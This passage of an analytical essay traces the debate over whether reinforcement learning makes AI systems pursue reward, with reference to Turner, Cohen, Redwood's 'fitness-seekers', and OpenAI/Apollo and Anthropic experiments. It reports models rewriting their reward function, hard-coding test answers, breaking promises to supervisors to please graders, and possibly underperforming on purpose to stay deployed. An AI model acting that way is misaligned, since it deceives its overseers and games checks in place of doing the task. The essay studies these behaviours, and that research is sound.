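Turner's rubbish-binning robot illustrates the argument. Suppose a computer records a 1 whenever rubbish goes into the bin. The robot can't tell from its experience whether the binned rubbish or the recorded 1 is what counts. It can find out by writing a 1 into the computer without binning anything.

Say the robot earns 0.8 a day from honest work and gives the second idea a 10 per cent chance. If that idea is right, the robot earns 1 on the day of the test and on every day after it. If it is wrong, the robot loses one day's 0.8 and goes back to work. Over N days, the expected gain from testing is

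0.1 × 0.2 × N − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.02N − 0.72

so the test is worth making if the robot plans more than 36 days ahead. Over 1,000 days it gains about 19, while over ten days it loses about half a point. Cohen accordingly thought that a short-sighted agent might escape the argument, because the fourth assumption would fail. Ring and Orseau's agent had to be fairly sure of its delusion box before using it. An agent that can run experiments needs only a suspicion.

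If the test works, the robot has a reason to secure the signal and to stop anyone from taking it back. Under the last two assumptions, it would probably succeed. One reader could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. That objection seems fair, because none of them specifies how much of the world the robot would need. The argument also needs the premise that more control over the world always makes the reward at least a little safer.

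All this describes a planner that already cares about whatever its reward is evidence of. Turner and Pope objected that training might not produce such a planner, and Cohen answered them in a forum post for an essay prize. He accepted that a system trained only to win at chess might collect reward without trying to. He then imagined a system that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to notice what brings reward and do more of that, which Cohen called deliberate reward optimization. He argued that a system that had found this useful in new games would try it elsewhere too.

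His opponents on Twitter said that such a system could, like people, start with some idea of what success in a game looks like and update it. Cohen replied that if reward is the measure of success, pursuing one amounts to pursuing the other. That doesn't necessarily follow, because someone watching an unfamiliar sport can use the scoreboard to work out the rules without wanting to change the numbers on it. Cohen's example does show how a system could learn to pay attention to reward, but the system must observe its reward while it can still act on it, which a standard policy gradient learner does not do.

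One commenter on the post agreed that an advanced agent would form hypotheses about reward, but said the question was which goals would drive it. A monk, for example, may suspect that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them, because taking them would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that his first assumption says the agent *will* investigate where reward comes from, not just that it could, and he regretted not making this clearer. This makes the argument consistent, but the first assumption then contains much of the disputed conclusion.

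The commenter also suggested that an agent might chase a high score because it likes games or is competitive, without valuing reward for its own sake. Cohen thought this made no difference. He said that if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing his deeper reasons. But motives matter for Turner's claim, since an agent that collects points because it likes games might stop once collecting points no longer involved playing a game.

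Cohen and the commenter also disagreed about human beings. Cohen thought Turner and Pope's case relied on treating people as pure reinforcement learners, and he pointed to inborn drives such as sexual attraction. The commenter replied that Turner and Pope's account also includes inborn reward circuits and learning by prediction. That was correct, but an inborn reward circuit differs from an inborn desire. If genes supply some desires directly, the fact that people do not live for reward is weaker evidence about a machine that has only its training.

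In the same post, Cohen conceded that past discussions of AI alignment had assumed reinforcement learners would consider only the idea that the physical signal is what counts, and that Turner and Pope were right to find this unlikely. He named no one, so his claim about past discussions is hard to check. But he was arguing that reward-seeking is dangerous, so he had no obvious motive to agree with Turner about what earlier writers had assumed.

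### From reward to fitness

More recent defenders start from selection, as Christiano did. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) compares the forecast that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake with Turner's forecast that reward "chisels" many context-dependent habits of thought into a system, and with a third that an AI might end up with almost any long-term goal. The justification for all three is that an AI with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

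The model's example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing another AI model that grades its work. A habit of thought gains influence over the agent's later behaviour if it leads to high reward in training. Wanting reward does this, but so does wanting something else and scoring well in order to be deployed and pursue it later, and so does a mix of narrower habits that each help with part of the training. On this model, much of Turner's reply to the selection argument is right, because selection on behaviour does not by itself favour wanting reward over the other motives. To predict which motive a system will have, one also has to say which one training is likely to reach first, or which is simplest.

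The model also leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motives, as its author later acknowledged in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. Turner's raspberry-loving agent depends on that kind of deliberation, because it avoids the blueberry after foreseeing how the blueberry would change its tastes.

*Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also find some related kinds of AI plausible. It calls the whole family "fitness-seekers". A classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode. Another fitness-seeker might want each of its actions to be strongly reinforced, or might want to be deployed regardless of the reward it gets. These goals are simple and apply across all of training, and an AI with such a goal does not need to work out why a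 good score would serve a long-term goal.

The differences affect what the AI would do. If a perfect score would look suspicious and get a model withdrawn, a model that wants reward on this episode would still take the perfect score, while one that wants to be deployed would drop a few points on purpose. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* similarly distinguishes a model that wants reward only for the current episode from one that wants reward for every model that shares its weights. The second could have a reason to give up reward now for more later.

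By 2026 these defenders had moved away from reward in the narrow sense, and they were less alarmed than Cotra or Cohen had been about what such a system would do. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood described the misalignment of current models as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Redwood judged fitness-seekers notably safer than "classic schemers" in many ways, though still a serious concern.

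### A toy model of when reward-seeking wins

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) opens by asking, "When is or isn't reward the optimization target?" It accepts that a system can earn high reward without representing reward. In the extreme case it describes, the system has memorized a good action for every training environment. It then uses a mathematical model to ask when training would favour reasoning about reward instead.

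The model sorts every attempt at a task into two kinds. In some attempts the system reasons about how to get reward, and in the rest it relies on "local skill", meaning habits that work in that environment. If p is the probability of reasoning about reward, then

expected reward = p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

Either skill improves faster the more often the system uses it, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. Progress in one environment can also carry over to others.

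Suppose, for illustration, that p starts at 0.01 and that expected reward is 0.6 when the system reasons about reward and 0.5 when it does not. As in the example of the robot and its button, the push from training is the slope of expected reward with respect to the log-odds. Assume also that what the system learns about seeking reward carries over fully to other environments, while local skills do not carry over at all.

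| What training pushes up | Push with 1 environment | Push with 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system reasons about reward | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Its skill when it does | 0.0024 | 2.4 |
| Its skill when it does not | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With one environment, local skill gets 99 per cent of the practice and soon overtakes reward-seeking. Training then discourages reasoning about reward, even though it was the better strategy at the start. With 1,000 environments, reward-seeking improves about ten times as fast as local skill and takes over. While reward-seeking is rare, the training it receives depends on its frequency multiplied by the number of environments, so if it starts out ten times rarer, it needs roughly ten times as many environments to win.

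*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern, in which the number of environments at which reward-seeking wins rises as the starting probability falls. The relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The author also ran simulations in which environments differ and learning carries over better between similar ones. These covered 16 numbers of environments, from 1 to 10,000, and three ways of arranging the environments in an abstract space. Reward-seeking again became more likely as environments were added, provided that it had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skill. The author adjusted the scale separately for each arrangement, so only the slopes of the lines mean much, not the particular numbers of environments.

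The model adds a condition under which the selection argument fails. Turner's robot has one task and can get by on local habits, but if the model's assumptions hold, such habits may not be enough for a language model that trains on thousands of tasks. The assumptions are strong, and the author called several of them unrealistic. For instance, the model assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means does not help a system that is also thinking about reward. One commenter wanted the model to account for the effort of reasoning about reward, since a habit that only adds to local skill might not be worth that effort. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

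Another commenter asked whether the model was meant to distinguish an AI that seizes its own reward signal from one that games a reward for its user's fitness, perhaps by forcing the user to exercise forever. The author said no. Even an AI that gives its user sensible exercise advice could count as a reward-seeker if it gives the advice because it has thought about what the grader wants. Reward-seeking in this sense is much broader than wireheading, so evidence for it is not necessarily evidence that a system would seize its reward signal.

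### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking in this broad sense in real models. They cited Turner's 2022 essay for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward, and counted a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about its grader guide its behavior.

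They trained two copies of a model further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other's these preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its training, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent after learning that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

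The test works like the sign on the disconnected reward button, and by the later stage of training, o3 was responding strongly to the sign. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the possibility that the models might simply have become more obedient to whatever the documents said.

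Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. They also treated reward-seeking as something a model may do on only some kinds of task. They cite Turner for the claim about definitions, but within those limits their result is evidence against his prediction.

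## How Turner's own claim changed after 2022

Turner has kept revising his view, so anyone who claims to have always held it has to specify which version they mean. He changed his 2022 essay twice with a dated note and at least once without one, and in December 2025 he gave up one of its arguments.

### Edits to the essay

Turner added the first note to *Reward is not the optimization target* on 15 November 2022, four months after publishing it. He had originally written that, in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In the note, he called this "not true in general", and he rewrote the post to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

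Williams's update rule shows what was wrong with the first wording. Suppose the robot with the reward button can also see a lamp, and

log-odds of pressing = b + w × lamp

where the lamp counts as 1 when lit and 0 when dark. Both b and w start at 0, so the robot presses half the time and ignores the lamp. It then happens to press while the lamp is lit, and gets its reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline of zero, b and w each rise by 0.1 × 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The robot now presses 73 per cent of the time when the lamp is lit and 62 per cent when it is dark. The lamp played no part in the first press, so the reward has created a new habit of responding to it.

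Van Merwijk had assumed that Turner shared the view that reward acts only by reinforcing computations already in the model, which is close to the version Turner withdrew. The correction also weakens the essay slightly, because a network that has never used information about reward could still start to use it. Some of the old idea remains near the end of the essay, which still says that "what reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it".

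On 18 September 2023, Turner added a note at the top limiting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Model-free methods learn what to do without first learning to predict the results of actions. The note narrows the essay less than it seems, because Turner left his original answer about other algorithms in place. There he wrote that he had also considered a few model-based systems and thought "the key lessons apply to the general case". He also thought that the claim about goals should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. In a footnote on his website, he says he expects similar conclusions for model-based methods, except AIXI, and suggests that the key factor is how much of a system's computation is search at the moment it acts.

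Another change has no dated note. In the forum copy, Turner concludes from the claim about goals that reward is "not an optimization target at all". On his website, the same sentence concludes more mildly that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI". His December 2025 follow-up uses the milder wording when quoting the 2022 essay. The stronger wording is probably the original, since another forum post quotes the passage with that wording.

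The stronger sentence conflicts with Turner's concession, later in the essay, that reward *can* be an agent's target. The milder one adds little to the claim about definitions, which Hubinger and van Merwijk said they had understood in 2019. Someone who objected to the sentence on the forum would not find the same wording on Turner's website.

### AlphaZero and the question of scope

Critics also disputed how many systems the claim covers. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, has a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position. Before each move, a tree search uses those estimates to compare possible continuations.

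In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern mocked Turner for treating systems like AlphaZero as annoying exceptions, as if no future AI would "plan" or "search". Turner replied that searching over a network's estimates does not make the whole system optimize for reward. It might instead optimize something that had correlated with reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces". He would agree with Gwern if most of AlphaZero's optimizing power came from search on the reward itself, but he thought it did not.

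Gwern answered that tree search, given enough time, converges on the true value of every move. The network only stores the results of earlier searches so the program doesn't have to repeat them, and storing them doesn't change what the search calculates. He pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead. Suppose one move in Go wins 95 per cent of the time, usually by one point, and another wins 85 per cent of the time by twenty points. If the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first move is worth 0.9 and the second 0.7, so the program takes the narrow win.

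Gwern was right about what the search converges on, but in practice the search stops long before it converges. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million lines of play. Near the end of a game the search can reach actual results, while in the opening it depends almost entirely on the network. The share of AlphaZero's strength that comes from search on the true reward therefore varies during a game.

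More search would not have settled the argument, because in Go the reward is the result of the game. A program optimizing for winning and one optimizing for a reward of 1 would play the same moves, and neither could plan to control the reward directly, because its model contains only a board. Turner listed winning as something other than reward that AlphaZero might be optimizing, whereas Gwern treated playing to win as optimizing reward, so they could disagree about whether reward is the program's target even if they agreed about every move it makes.

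Another commenter distinguished direct optimization, in which a system searches for the best action, from amortized optimization, in which a network has learned to imitate the results of such searches. The commenter expected future AI to combine the two, as AlphaGo did, and thought most of the danger would come from that combination. Turner agreed with much of this and repeated that AIXI maximizes reward in theory, but he did not count AIXI as an architecture that anyone had produced.

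In a later thread, Gwern argued that the September 2023 note did not fix the claim, because a policy gradient method can train a network that then pursues reward by itself. His example has two levers, only one of which is worth pulling. REINFORCE trains a simple network to pull the left one. If somebody swaps the levers after training, the network keeps pulling left. His second network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its parameters no longer change.

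Gwern gave no payoff rates, but five failures is a plausible number. If the good lever pays on 80 per cent of pulls and the bad one on 20 per cent, a failure is four times as likely after a swap. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 1,000, five failures multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not. A network that learns to switch at that point behaves as if it had done this calculation.

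The example refutes any claim that policy gradient methods *cannot* produce a system that works out where reward is and goes there. The network in the example receives its past rewards as an input, which does not happen in the standard set-up, but a language model that reads its test results before trying again is in a similar position. The example does not refute the claim about definitions. Gwern himself wrote that both model-free and model-based methods may or may not produce something that optimizes reward.

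A critic in another discussion called the essay harmful and said it covered only a "narrow (and largely obsolete)" class of agents that excluded language models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the use of policy gradients to train nearly all leading language models. The criticism makes more sense if it is about what training produces, because a network trained by a model-free method can still contain a model of the world.

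Others proposed more modest versions of Turner's claim. One forum writer suggested that current training methods do not *necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function, and admitted that this was more obviously true but less interesting. *Two notions of a goal* agreed with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but denied that reward merely shapes their dispositions. Another participant compared the question to asking whether gradient descent converges, which depends on the details. Writers on AI risk could much more easily have always held one of these versions than the prediction in Turner's essay.

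### The December 2025 essay

By 2025, language models often cheated on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected answers to tests into a program instead of solving the problem. People asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the optimization target after all. He nearly agreed, and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had been wrong. He then decided that his essay was not about that kind of cheating.

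Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, blamed the term "reward hacking". An influential 2016 paper had defined it to cover both specification gaming and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function to always return the maximum. Turner thought nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming.

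The 2022 text supports Turner here, although this could look like a convenient retreat. The text's definition of a reward optimizer requires choosing reward over the task, and hard-coding test answers does not involve that choice. Redwood Research, which takes reward-seeking much more seriously than Turner does, also classifies a habit of hard-coding answers as reward hacking, not fitness-seeking.

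Some cases are harder to classify. One commenter recalled a model that was supposed to speed up a program but instead overwrote the timer to read zero. Another considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming, but accepted that there were probably edge cases.

Turner also listed the claim about definitions separately, and admitted in a footnote that he should have done so in 2022. That omission helps explain why the argument over priority went so badly, since this was the claim his critics most often said they already knew. He also qualified the claim about goals, which now applies "in realistic settings".

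Turner withdrew his argument that a system will have acquired other goals before it learns what reward is. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present when reinforcement learning starts, and it can strengthen them. Turner explained that in 2022 he had not understood language models well and had mostly pictured a robot with a person pressing its reward button.

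This was a major concession to his critics. Ngo had told him in 2022 that any sufficiently intelligent system would know about reward, and Christiano's argument concerned systems that already understood the world well. Turner has since added a comment under the blue room example in the website version of his essay, accepting that RLHF "may well reinforce such thoughts".

Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a trained system will pursue reward directly, partly because of pretrained knowledge. A model may also have learned from its training text that smart AIs always try to get reward, and then behave that way. And he now thinks developers can steer models quite easily, so someone who wanted a reward-seeking model could probably get one just by telling it to seek reward. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously.

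### Two predictions

Turner set out what would prove him wrong. His first prediction fails if a credible published result shows a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the task over the task without the signal, more than 70 per cent of the time and on varied tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from ordinary training, and not from instructions to maximize reward or from examples of doing so.
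3. The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction fails only if the first fails and there is evidence that the model was not imitating what it had read about AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI, reliably removing the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

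The predictions are much easier to check than anything in the 2022 essay, but the third condition is awkward. Turner says in the same essay that a system can be a reward optimizer without tampering, if it chooses actions *because* they maximize reward. Such a system would not falsify his prediction unless it also tried to influence the signal. "Deceiving" is also a broad word. A model that writes a false but impressive report is deceiving its grader, which could count as either an unintended way to complete the task or an attack on the process that assigns reward.

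Commenters disagreed about whether the distinction matters in practice. One saw little difference between gaming a specification and pursuing reward, because a deployed model normally has no reward signal to overwrite. Another answered that if a model wanted its reward, developers should worry less about it acquiring an unintended goal and more about securing the reward function. Models that keep learning after deployment might still receive rewards.

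### Tests of whether models want reward

The main experiment on tampering that Turner cites is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models on a series of tasks, each easier to game than the last, then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward function. Turner reports that Claude did this in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.024 per cent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, says only that the rate was below 1 per cent, which is consistent with Turner's count but does not confirm it.

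Turner thought his essay had predicted this result. A model that tampers so rarely certainly does not choose reward reliably. But it may not have considered tampering at all in the other trials, so they do not show that it weighed reward against the task and preferred the task. The 2026 review also notes that some models rewrote their reward function though nobody had trained them to, and that neither retraining them not to game tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review adds that the series of tasks was artificial and might not arise in normal training, which makes the study weak evidence for either side.

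In December 2025 Turner wrote that there was no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering. He argued that a model's written reasoning doesn't show whether it is optimizing for reward, because "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of describing doing well, a phrase picked up from its training data, or a step towards some other goal. The 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing how it behaves.

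In their first attempts, they changed a model's beliefs about only one party's wishes, and the model often assumed that others wanted the same thing. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership must want it too. After that, they always made the model believe that two parties wanted conflicting things, so that it could not satisfy both.

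Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood trained them on coding tasks. They measured how much each model switched between two harmless ways of writing a list in Python, depending on which one it believed the grader preferred. In the original version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the preferred style became 33 percentage points more common. In the version that had learned to cheat, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original version and 15 in the version that had learned to cheat. The documents that changed the models' beliefs never mentioned editing tests.

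This is a problem for Turner's separation of specification gaming from caring about the grader, though not for his definitions. The two differ, but training that rewarded the first seems to have increased the second. If that holds more widely, frequent specification gaming is some evidence that reward-seeking will follow, even if the gaming is not itself reward-seeking.

The published test closest to the choice in Turner's definition is probably a toy one in which a user asks for one thing and a note about the grader indicates that something else will score better. In one version, the user wants an odd number and the grader rewards even ones. Bronson Schoen, of Apollo Research, reported that o3 increasingly favoured hints about reward over the direct instruction as its training went on. However, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* warns that the test may not distinguish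 reward-seeking from other motives, including scheming. Asking the model about its motives did not help much, because it reasoned at length about what its questioners wanted it to think they wanted.

OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded or graded as this kind of training continued. A model can think about its grader without doing what it rewards, so this is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a stronger result from Anthropic. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. At least some of its reward had therefore depended on that representation.

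In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic disputed that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The critic argued that Claude Opus did not act as it would if it were trying to satisfy a user, or even to fool a "dumb judge", and seemed to be "just obeying an overpowering urge". This is close to Turner's view that past reward builds up habits. A researcher on the contrasting-beliefs experiment replied that they had tried to test the point rigorously and did not know what would convince the critic. Both could be right if models seek reward on some kinds of task and not on others.

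None of these later experiments meets Turner's conditions, because the models did what they thought a grader would like without trying to alter the reward signal. But the results make his broader forecast, that trained systems will not mainly pursue reward, seem less likely than it did when he repeated it in December 2025.

### Turner and revisionism

Turner's 2024 footnote against revisionism was about the dangers of scaling up models, so his later changes of mind about reward do not contradict it. But readers can reasonably hold him to the same standard, and he mostly meets it. He dated two of his three main edits, listed his mistakes and explained why he made them.

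He does less well on two points. He added no note to the rewritten sentence about reward and goodness, although the rewrite removed the essay's most sweeping conclusion. In December 2025, he also described the essay as a response to forecasts of doom such as Yudkowsky's list, which the 2022 essay never mentioned.

The comments on his December essay show that general statements about what everyone believed can be unreliable. One reader felt that "no one actually thinks the AI will care about literal reward", then remembered Bostrom's book and wondered whether some people did. The next person to reply thought it "pretty plausible" that AIs would care about literal reward.
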